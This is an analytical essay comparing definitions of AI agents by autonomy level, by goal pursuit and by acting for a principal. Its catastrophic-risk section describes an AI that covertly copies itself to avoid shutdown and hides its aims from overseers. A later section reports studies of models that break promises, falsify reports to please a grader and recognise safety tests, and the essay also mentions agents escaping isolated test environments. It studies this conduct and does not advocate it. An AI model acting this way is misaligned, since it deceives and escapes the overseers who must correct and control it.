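| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | The developer controls all possible functions and when they run |
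| Router | Which set path the program takes | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | The developer controls the functions, the system controls when each runs |
| Tool call | How a function runs | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | The developer controls the functions and when they run, the system controls how |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues, and with what | `while llm_should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | The developer controls high-level functions, the system controls which to run, when and how |
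| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself | `create_and_run_code(user_request)` | The developer defines high-level functions, the system controls all possible functions and when they run |

A landlord's office that receives repair requests by email could use a model at each level. At the lowest level, the model summarises each email and the program prints the summary for the staff. As a router, the model chooses whether the email goes to the plumbing or electrical queue. With a tool call, the model supplies the tenant's address and a date to a booking function. A multi-step agent checks the plumber's calendar, makes the booking, writes to the tenant and continues until it judges the job finished. If the office has no function for booking on a new plumber's website, a fully autonomous agent can write and run a program that submits the website's form.

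The levels do not form an even scale. At the router level the system controls when each function runs, but at the tool-call level the essay assigns that control to the developer, even though the code there lets the model choose the tool. A simple processor makes no plans, so it fails the essay's definition of an agent and serves only as a zero point. The essay also lists differences between agents that the levels leave out, such as proactivity, which is how much a system does without a user setting the goal. An agent that watches a refrigerator and buys food without the owner's knowledge is highly proactive, yet a programmer could build it with little more than a router.

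A larger problem is that the thesis ties risk to the control a *user* cedes, but the table tracks control passing from the *developer* to the system. The landlord in the example didn't decide which functions the program contained. She chose the product, connected it to the office mailbox and perhaps switched off an approval step, and none of those choices affects the program's level in the table. An investigator who relied on the table would examine the developer closely and could overlook the deployer.

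### Fourteen values and three patterns of risk

The paper then discusses fourteen values in turn: accuracy, assistiveness, consistency, efficiency, equity, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, relevance, safety, security, sustainability, trust and truthfulness. The January essay had sixteen, but the paper drops speed and scientific progress and replaces interoperability with flexibility. The values come from what researchers and vendors write about agents, so the list includes both moral concerns such as equity and product features such as relevance.

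For most of the values, the paper describes a possible benefit and a risk, and marks how the risk changes as autonomy increases. An inherent risk comes from the underlying model and is present at every level of autonomy. A countervailing risk can rise or fall with more autonomy, depending on circumstances. An amplified risk grows with each level. One value can have two marks, as truthfulness does, because language models produce falsehoods at every level and a more autonomous agent can spread them further.

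Safety is one of the values that agents put at greater risk, though robots can also take over dangerous work, such as defusing bombs or removing poisons. Steps that look safe one at a time can combine into something harmful. An agent that operates a screen and mouse can also delete files, impersonate its user on social media or spend money from a stored credit card without setting off any alarm, because its actions look like the user's own. The paper predicts that the risk will rise with autonomy, because people design guardrails for a limited scope and a more autonomous system keeps creating processes outside it. This reasoning is persuasive for a system that writes its own programs, but it explains much less about the difference between a router and a tool call, since in both cases the developer listed every function in advance.

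They also mark privacy as amplified. An agent may offer the modest benefit of keeping a transaction confidential from everyone except its provider. But to be useful, it may need to know where its user is going and whom she is meeting, and it may have access to her contacts and calendar. With access to her phone conversations and social media accounts, it could publish intimate details about the people she talks to without their consent.

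The paper's appendix describes simple processors as having strictly limited access to data and fully autonomous agents as having unrestricted access, but nothing in the code patterns determines what data a system can access. A program that only prints summaries can read a whole hospital's records, and a code-writing agent can work in an empty folder. An investigator assessing privacy would learn more from the list of accounts an agent can open than from its level.

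Equity combines inherent and countervailing risk. If a model's training data over-represents some countries, the bias carries over into whatever anyone builds on it, whether a summariser or a recruiting agent. But a meeting assistant that displays how long each person has spoken may help quieter participants. Under equity, the authors also expect the risk of job loss to grow as an agent comes to resemble an artificial worker more than a tool, but suggest that agents that improve fairness could help employers keep staff. They do not seem to have settled on the overall effect, because they mark equity as moving in both directions in the main text but mark its risk as only rising in the appendix.

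AI agents can increase or reduce efficiency. An agent can save a user time by organising her documents, or it can introduce a chain of errors that takes longer to fix than the task would have taken. In a hypothetical case, an agent saves 30 minutes on each task, but each mistake takes four hours to find and repair. Over ten tasks it saves five hours before repairs, so the user gains an hour if it makes one mistake and loses three hours if it makes two. More autonomy lets the agent attempt more tasks but also makes the chains of errors longer, so whether it saves time depends on how accurate it is and how much control the user keeps.

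### Whose harms the list includes

The list covers many people whom an autonomy score leaves out. Workers appear under assistiveness and equity. The essay also includes people whose data went into the models, often without their consent, and who may fall further behind those who build the technology. Truthfulness covers the targets of scams, since an agent could tailor a false story to one person's fears and post it on several platforms. Sustainability covers anyone affected by AI models' carbon emissions and use of drinking water. Humanlikeness covers users, some of whom may come to depend on an agent emotionally.

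Responsibility gets much less attention. The fourteen values do not include accountability, a person's ability to contest a decision, or the balance of power between large companies and everyone else. The essay does mention concentrated power, but as a reason to favour open-source development, which would also suit Hugging Face's business. The way the list was compiled probably explains these gaps. Companies advertise efficiency and humanlike conversation, and researchers write about safety and bias, but few companies promise on their product pages that a customer can appeal. If a benefits office's agent wrongly refused a claim, the list would prompt an analyst to check accuracy and equity, but not to ask who has to hear the appeal.

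The values also overlap. When an agent emails a patient's file to a stranger, an analyst could record the harm under privacy, security, safety and trust. This repetition is harmless in a checklist and may even help someone notice the problem, but if anyone adds up the harms, the same email would count four times. Trust and truthfulness skew the total further toward harm, because they are listed with risks but no benefits.

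### Choosing the interests and weighing them

A values-based approach lists the interests that count, and a risk-benefit approach weighs them against one another. Mitchell and colleagues do both, but a reader can accept their list of values and still disagree with how they weigh them. A hospital might adopt all fourteen values and still treat patient confidentiality as a duty that no amount of saved time can offset. A software company might agree that privacy counts but give it so little weight that it never changes a decision. Weighing can also hide who bears the harm. If an agent saves its user an hour but publishes her friend's diagnosis, the net benefit to the two of them combined might be positive, even though the friend gained nothing.

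The case against full autonomy depends on weighing its risks against its benefits. The paper argues that risk to people grows as they cede control, and that an agent able to write and run its own code without limits could override human control. Semi-autonomous agents may have benefits that outweigh their risks, depending on their tasks and on how people control them. The paper concludes that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because they have many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. A separate paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), also opposes full autonomy.

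Since people can already use multi-step agents, the relevant comparison is between the last two levels. Let B₄ and R₄ be the benefit and risk of a multi-step agent, and B₅ and R₅ those of a fully autonomous one. The last step makes things worse if it adds more risk than benefit, that is, if R₅ − R₄ is greater than B₅ − B₄. The paper's three patterns show whether each risk rises or falls, but not by how much. This table uses invented figures to show why the size of each change matters.

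| System | Benefit | Risk | Benefit minus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step agent | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Fully autonomous agent, version A | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Fully autonomous agent, version B | 90 | 45 | 45 |

The last step adds 25 units of risk in both versions. It adds 10 units of benefit in version A, so the paper's conclusion is right, but 40 in version B, so the conclusion is wrong. In both versions, risk and benefit rise with autonomy, as the paper reports.

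The appendix goes a little further by shading each value at each level to show whether benefits exceed, roughly equal or fall short of risks. If every value had the same shade at the top level, readers could judge that level on its own without weighting the values. But the only support for each shade is a short phrase, such as "complete system compromise becomes possible", so a reader who disagreed with a shade would have no measurement to check.

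The paper's best reason for thinking that the last step is unusually large is security. At the first four levels, the paper points out, developers control the code an agent can access, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that creates and runs new code may open a breach that no developer foresaw. This is a real difference in kind between the last two levels, but its size depends on the agent's environment. A code-writing agent on a machine without internet access cannot send anything out, while a multi-step agent with an ordinary email tool can leak a customer list in one call.

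The finding of no clear benefit is harder to defend. In their own summary, the authors write that assistiveness, efficiency, equity and relevance may increase with autonomy, and that some people would add sustainability. They may mean that a multi-step agent could mostly provide every benefit of full autonomy. Their description of assistiveness fits this reading, since they say multi-step agents can manage entire workflows without intervention, which leaves little for full autonomy to add. Sustainability fits less well, because the hope is for solutions to environmental problems that no human foresaw, and the authors write that the ability to find them increases with autonomy.

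The paper's historical evidence comes from nuclear false alarms. In 1980, according to the paper, computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking other warning systems. The case is good evidence for requiring human confirmation before an irreversible act, but poor evidence about levels of autonomy. A warning computer that displays an alert and leaves the decision to officers would rank near the bottom of the paper's scale, and the danger came from what the officers might have done in response.

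### Objections and the authors' replies

Research and marketing generally do not distinguish levels of agent. The authors argue that this has caused much of the confusion about the term "agent", and that distinguishing levels lets them single out full autonomy as the problem.

Others think full autonomy is worth having. Some researchers hope to learn about human intelligence by building complete agents, and the paper cites the film-maker Alex Garland's idea that strong AI could offset human irrationality. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and supporters expect it to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. If such a system would have to be fully autonomous, as one philosopher has argued, the paper's position rules it out. The paper responds that if anyone develops it, humans should always keep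 some control. That is reasonable, but the paper does not estimate how much of the hoped-for benefit would remain under that control, and weighing the benefits against the risks depends on this estimate.

The criticism on the paper's Hugging Face page is informal, and chatbots wrote much of it, including two long critiques that readers posted, one generated by DeepSeek R1 and one by Gemini. Both object that the paper offers little evidence from real deployments and gives too little weight to benefits, such as those in disaster response. A commenter replying to the first pointed out that posting a plausible but wrong machine-written critique illustrates the paper's warning about misplaced trust.

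The complaint about evidence was still partly justified in February 2025. Real accidents have happened since, including the database deletions described earlier. But an agent can delete a database with a single existing command, so those cases show the risk of careless permissions at several levels, not a risk specific to agents that write new code.

Part of the argument does not depend on adding up risks and benefits. The paper closes by stressing that people must be able to say "no" when a system moves away from human values and goals. Someone who can no longer stop an agent also cannot act on learning that she underestimated the risk. This is a strong reason to keep a working way to interrupt agents at every level, including robots that do not write code.

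### Coding agents and the top level

The essay's table places a system at the top level when the model writes and executes new code. The paper's introduction adds the condition that the agent does so "beyond predefined constraints", and the essay's text has a similar phrase, "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer". Whether a definition includes this condition matters more now because agents that write and run new code have become ordinary tools. In *use agents or be left behind*, Dettmers (2026) describes eight months of automating his own work with agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code.

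A coding agent repairing a login page may write a test, run it, read the error and write another test. Each pass can produce code that no developer foresaw, so the agent is at the top level of the table even if its user approves every command.

Hugging Face's own software also meets the table's test. The *smolagents documentation*, the manual for the company's library of agent-building tools, contains a version of the table that the essay adapted. Its top row, labelled "Code Agents", describes a model that acts in code and can define its own tools. The essay labels the corresponding row "fully autonomous agent". In version 1.26.0 of the library, the default type of agent writes its tool calls in Python code, according to Hugging Face. On a literal reading of the essay's table, developers should not build this default type.

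That is very unlikely to be the intended meaning. In the conversation with All Tech Is Human, Mitchell praised smolagents for its advice on keeping human oversight and for its use of a sandbox, which isolates running code from the rest of the computer. She therefore seems to count a limit on where code runs as a constraint. But Hugging Face's *Agents*, a guided tour of the library, offers a choice between a secure sandbox and running the code locally, which it labels "potentially unsecure". The same agent could therefore be below the top level when it runs in a sandbox and at the top level when it runs locally.

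Whether an agent goes beyond its constraints depends on what counts as a constraint. If it is a list of permitted operations, any agent with a general programming language has already gone beyond it. If it is a barrier around the code, the login-page agent stays within its constraints in a sandbox without internet access, but probably goes beyond them on a laptop full of saved passwords. The Gemini critique raises the same difficulty when it notes that all software runs within some constraints. A barrier also has to keep the agent in, and *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (Fernández-Macías, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents got out of isolated test environments between May and July 2026.

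Sources therefore disagree on whether fully autonomous agents exist. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect released its agent Manus shortly after Mitchell's paper came out. Mitchell recalled that Manus was presented as fully autonomous, and she called it an example of what had worried her. Lassiter and Bent, writing in September 2026, report that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) studies agents that can send email, manage files and execute shell commands, which let them write and run programs. But it places them at about level 2 on Mirsky's (2025) scale from 0 to 5, because they cannot reliably recognise when a task exceeds their competence. To reach level 3, an agent must notice its limits and hand the task to a person. That improvement would make it safer, so a regulator who assumed that more autonomy always brings more risk would misread the score.

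A ban that used the table's wording would cover most coding agents, including closely supervised ones. A ban on code "beyond predefined constraints" would encourage each developer to argue that its own settings count as constraints. A rule based on permissions, like the cut-off by access rights discussed earlier, would distinguish the sandboxed agent from the one on the laptop. To address the concern raised in the paper, the rule would also have to cover whether the agent can change its own permissions and whether someone can stop it while it runs.

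### Overseers who stop paying attention

The authors prefer a semi-autonomous agent, with a person in control, to a fully autonomous one. The DeepSeek critique objected that monitoring fast, complex decisions tires people and leads to mistakes. Two of the authors have since made a similar argument much more fully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

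An agent's user has to get her task done while judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, tool calls and reports faster than she can read them, and it keeps asking for permission. After a while she approves requests without paying close attention, a habit known as approval fatigue. She also gets less practice at the work itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers trusted a coding agent to follow its stated plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They connect this to an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when she has to step in.

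Training could make this worse if a developer treats users' approvals as evidence of success, because the next version of the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that a tired person will accept. The authors describe this feedback loop as a possibility.

Their evidence is uneven. Researchers have studied overreliance on automation for decades, but for coding agents they draw partly on developers' accounts of their own experience, and a brain activity study they cite was about essay writing. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while a plan is under way. Data & Society, a research institute, made a related point when it announced an August 2026 event with Mitchell, saying that approval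 prompts and pause buttons work only if users can recognise a mistake and intervene before the consequences spread.

This later work supports the claim that ceding control is risky, but it weakens the case for stopping at multi-step agents. If human oversight works less well than it appears to, the agents that depend on it are riskier than they appear. In the invented example, suppose tired reviewers raise the multi-step agent's risk from 20 to 35. Its benefit minus risk then falls from 30 to 15, the same as version A of the fully autonomous agent, so keeping a person in charge has no advantage over that version until oversight improves.

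Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest many ways to improve human review of AI agents. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together. Deployers could enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also make sure the reviewer does not benefit from approving the output.

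One suggestion is for a deployer to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches, which would help supply the figures that the 2025 analysis lacks. If she caught 19 out of 20 in her first hour and 11 out of 20 in her fourth, the deployer would have a rough measure of how much protection her approval gives and when another reviewer should take over. The authors caution that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to evaluate the reviewers' performance.

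## Definitions by goal pursuit in arguments about catastrophic risk

Mitchell and colleagues ask how much control people hand over to a system. Researchers who worry about an AI catastrophe more often ask what the system is pursuing, because they fear an agent that works against its overseers. They define an agent as a system whose behaviour is best explained by a goal. Goal-directedness is therefore central to their definition, whereas it is one of four characteristics in Chan and colleagues' account.

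### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this idea its best-known form in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. Taking the intentional stance means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict its next move much better by assuming that it aims to win and will take an undefended queen than by trying to work out the move from the electrical state of the processor. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises the resulting definition, in which an agent is a system whose behaviour people can usefully understand as trying to optimise an objective.

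It is hard to say when such a description is useful enough. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock has the same effect as an agent trying to stop the water, but nobody would call it an agent. In 2018, Orseau and others tried to define this precisely by asking whether an objective gives a shorter description of the system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what the system actually does, so it could still count the rock as an agent.

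### A causal test

They instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, where a policy is the rule linking what a system observes to what it does. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

A mouse passes the test. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter reduces the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. It would also go left if that probability stayed at 0.9 but the ice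 made it slip three times out of four.

The same method distinguishes goals from means. The ice matters to the mouse only because the ice's position determines whether the mouse gets the cheese. If an experimenter removed that effect, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so the ice's position is a means and the cheese is the goal.

An installed thermostat does not count as an agent, because it does not adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching the unit on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooling unit would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

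Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that in most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy, meaning the behavior the system has learned, generally is not. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. For example, a warehouse robot might learn that turning left leads to its charging station, and its developers then freeze what it has learned. If someone moves the station to the right, the robot still turns left, although it would learn to turn right if it were trained again.

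Agents built on language models are harder to classify because, although their parameters are also frozen, they read new information as they work. If an update makes the "archive" command delete files permanently, a good coding agent with the release notes in its context window will probably stop using the command. An analyst could treat the notes as one more observation under an unchanged policy, or as information about how the world works that changed the policy.

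The causal test leads investigators to examine how developers built a system. Kenton and colleagues show why this matters with a recommender system. Earlier researchers had proposed training such a system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and concluded that it would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But companies commonly build such user models from records of past clicks. If people's opinions had responded differently to recommendations, those records would have been different, and so would the user model and the recommendations. The system therefore adapts to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. This problem was not visible in the original diagram of the system, which did not show where the user model came from.

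### Carlsmith's three conditions

The causal definition is broad enough to include a mouse, so arguments about catastrophe need further conditions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers systems that meet three conditions. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what the system could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

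Thermostats and forest fires do not plan. AlphaGo does, but its model of the world covers only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A system that can only answer questions may still meet all three conditions. A system that writes a business plan on request meets the planning condition only if it produces the plan to advance its own objectives.

Carlsmith argues in six steps, each of which assumes the earlier ones:

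1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build systems that meet the three conditions.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
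5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

He put the overall probability at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities for each step, so it is very sensitive to those estimates. Giving every step a probability of 80% produces a result of about 26%, while giving every step 60% produces about 5%.

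### From a goal to a loss of control

The third and fourth steps depend on a link between having a goal and seeking power. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more of it if the system keeps running, keeps the same goal and acquires more resources. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals, because very different final goals lead to them. Carlsmith's list, which follows Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, also includes greater cognitive ability and better technology. Under the causal definition in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward the agent observes.

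Suppose a company trains an agent to keep its website online, and the engineers plan to switch the agent off for a week. An agent that understands its situation can work out that the website is more likely to fail while the agent is off. It could reduce that risk by copying itself to another server. The engineers would object, so the plan is more likely to succeed if the agent hides the copy. If the agent is skilled enough, they may eventually be unable to stop it. It could do all this without being malicious or valuing survival for its own sake.

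Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to humanity as a whole in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that a system that people could switch off has a reason to end its dependence on them, and to hide its aims while it is weaker than they are. The paper describes two ways such a system could acquire a harmful goal. Developers may specify a goal that differs from what they meant, or the system may learn a different goal that happens to produce the right behaviour during training.

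A simple experiment provides some evidence that systems seek resources they were not told to seek. OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, though they received no direct reward for doing so. Carlsmith, who describes the experiment, says it is unclear how much planning these programs did.

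The argument can fail at several points. First, a system can have the wrong goal without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but the system is not trying to acquire more computing power or stop engineers from replacing it.

Training might also teach a system never to consider plans for gaining power, even when they would help. Carlsmith accepts this possibility because he regards the link between goals and power-seeking as an empirical claim. He doubts this would be easy to achieve, because the system would have to keep ignoring options that are useful according to its own model of the world.

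Whether an agent seeks power also depends on its circumstances. He points out that most people will not devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Close monitoring and narrow permissions could similarly keep an agent from seeking power by making it too hard to gain. People might also notice early failures and correct them before they spread. Finally, the argument assumes that the system has a goal stable enough to guide its plans.

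### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent catastrophic harm by building a capable system that has no goals. In their account, agency rests on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. They argue that a system needs all three to pose a catastrophic risk. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that learns only to estimate whether a photo shows a cat or a dog has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers artificially give cats twice as much weight.

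The proposed "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It would not treat what people write as fact. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company announces that its product is safe, the system records the statement and separately estimates whether the product is safe. A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a separate program would block the patch if that probability was too high.

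A newer paper makes a more formal case for the part that predicts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that training never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. A predictor that forecast a bank run would get no credit for causing one. Under stated assumptions, they prove that

probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

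R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The authors argue that R is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because training does not reward this. Anyone who built such a system would need evidence that both are small.

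The 2025 paper acknowledges that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by running it in an execution loop. A program would repeatedly ask the model what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer and feed back the result. The loop supplies the goal that the model lacks, so a system built with a non-agentic model may still be an agent. The 2026 proof does not cover such loops, and Bengio and colleagues also exclude human misuse and honest mistakes from its scope.

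### Which harms a goal-based definition covers

In these arguments, the affected party is humanity, including people who have never used AI. Harm can also begin before a developer releases anything. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system in an isolated test environment could still cause harm through the operators it communicates with. An investigator who accepts this will examine training and internal testing as well as the released product. She will also consider deception, since a system may score well on a safety test only because it has recognised the test. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between AI laboratories and between countries favours more autonomous systems, so those who could prevent the harm include AI companies and governments.

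Goal-based definitions are much less helpful with ordinary errors. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that loses money because it misjudged a share price from one whose objective is wrong. The agent described earlier, which deleted a live database after mistaking it for a test one, seems to have made the first kind of mistake. The customers lost their data, but looking for a harmful goal would do little to explain why.

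A system can harm privacy or employment even when it does exactly what its owner intends, for example by reading employees' messages or replacing a team of clerks. Misuse does not require a system with a stable goal either, since a criminal who uses a chatbot to write thousands of scam letters supplies the goal himself. Bengio and colleagues discuss misuse, but say that preventing it also takes security measures and laws.

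*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of risks for people who write safety standards, divides harms in a similar way. Its "Agency" chapter covers goal-directedness, deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation and persuasion, while bias and privacy are in a separate chapter on the impacts of AI. Gipiškis and colleagues explain that the categories are only an aid to searching and sometimes overlap. Even so, someone who consulted only the agency chapter when assessing an agent could easily overlook the agent's access to private messages.

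### Evidence on whether models have stable goals

A stable goal would guide a model's behaviour across many situations, including when nobody was checking. Research from 2025 and 2026 has found behaviour that looks goal-directed, but has not shown that models' goals are this stable.

Researchers can deliberately give a model a hidden objective. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a replica of an experimental model that four teams had investigated in an exercise to test auditing methods. The replica exploits flaws in the system that scores its answers and conceals that it does so. It is useful for practising detection, but it does not show how often ordinary training produces hidden objectives.

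*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) is a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception. The researchers looked for a goal that nobody had deliberately given a model, "reward-seeking", which is the tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. The grader is typically the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically when the grader rewards what developers want, so the researchers had to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what developers want.

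Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained them on invented news articles, academic papers and other documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact way of writing lists in code, while users prefer a longer way. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both styles work, so little else would explain a difference between the copies. If the first copy used the compact style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the difference would be 50 percentage points in the direction of the grader's preference. The design resembles Kenton and colleagues' causal test, except that the researchers change what the model is taught about the consequences of its actions rather than the consequences themselves.

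The documents had to describe a conflict between what the grader wanted and what someone else wanted. If the model had learned only that the grader likes compact code, it might have inferred that users like it too and written it to please them. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

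They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish its task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the opposite. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

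| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test showed the same pattern when a model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences. Training a model to cheat on tests also strengthened the tendency. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A model based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less, but it had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

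These results show that reinforcement learning can strengthen a goal-like tendency that developers did not intend, but not that o3 had a single goal everywhere. Højmark and colleagues say that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others, and they tested mainly coding tasks. The versions they tested also lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release.

Newer models provide similar evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with documents.

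Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misaligned behaviour of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly resembling an effort to perform well in training and evaluation. A related Redwood essay, *Fitness-Seekers*, argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself. It is therefore hard to tell which goal a model has, even when its behaviour looks purposeful.

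### Goals that observers read into systems

Critics can object that such goals exist only in the observer's description. Someone who says that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C is describing a switch in more colourful language, and someone who says that a model wants reward may be doing the same. This objection also underlies criticism of mental vocabulary in regulation.

Kenton and colleagues concede part of this point. In their method, what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the analyst includes. If a coding model pursues reward and the analyst's diagram includes test results but not reward, the method may label passing the tests as the goal. The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the diagram is. One common training design has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how good they are. A detailed diagram of this design shows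 two agents with different goals, while a coarser but still accurate one shows a single agent.

One reply is that governance needs only good predictions. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner, whatever its internal mechanism, if what it does is close enough to planning for people to predict its behaviour on that basis. For example, an inspector deciding whether to let an agent change its own monitoring settings needs to know whether it would switch off the monitoring to finish a task. She can test this without deciding whether the agent really wants anything.

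This answer works well for many rules, but it is weaker in the situations that matter most in arguments about catastrophe. One model might please its grader because approval is its final goal, and another because approval protects it from retraining. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between the two, because both models behave alike under supervision. Once the grader can no longer affect what the second model is pursuing, that model has no reason to keep pleasing the grader. An inspector who tests only the finished model under supervision might not be able to tell which kind it is. Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking during training, which would require saved versions of the model that usually only its developer can access.

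## Definitions by acting on behalf of a principal

Lawyers and economists tend to ask whom an agent acts for rather than what goal it pursues. This is the second of the two senses of "agent" that Franklin and Graesser distinguished. In this sense, an AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a principal, much as an estate agent sells a house for its owner. The owner worries that the agent will hide an offer from her or agree to a price she never approved, and is unlikely to worry about a catastrophe.

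### The economic problem and the legal relationship

Economists call one party a principal and another an agent when the principal relies on the agent, who has different information and incentives. Suppose a bakery owner hires a buyer to purchase flour. She cannot easily tell how skilled he is before she hires him, or whether a high price afterwards was due to a poor harvest or his laziness. She could pay him a bonus for getting a good price. If careful bargaining takes effort he values at $60 and raises his chance of getting a good price from 50% to 80%, the bonus has to be at least $200 to make the effort worthwhile for him, because 0.3 × $200 = $60. Economists call what she spends on supervising and motivating him, plus the losses that remain, "agency costs".

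The legal relationship is narrower than the economic one. American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under its definition, the principal must agree that another person will act on her behalf and under her control, and that person must agree to do so. Both must be legal persons, which include companies and governments. The agent then owes the principal fiduciary duties, which means he must put her interests ahead of his own. Economists treat company directors as agents of the shareholders, but the Restatement's definition excludes them.

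A comment in the Restatement also rules out software, on the grounds that computer programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that "at present" leaves room for a different rule as technology advances. Legal scholars disagree about whether software could ever qualify as an agent.

### Where AI agents resemble human agents

Kolt draws on both traditions. He defines AI agents by their technical capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. He uses agency law to identify what could go wrong, but doesn't argue that AI agents are agents in law. One of his examples is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

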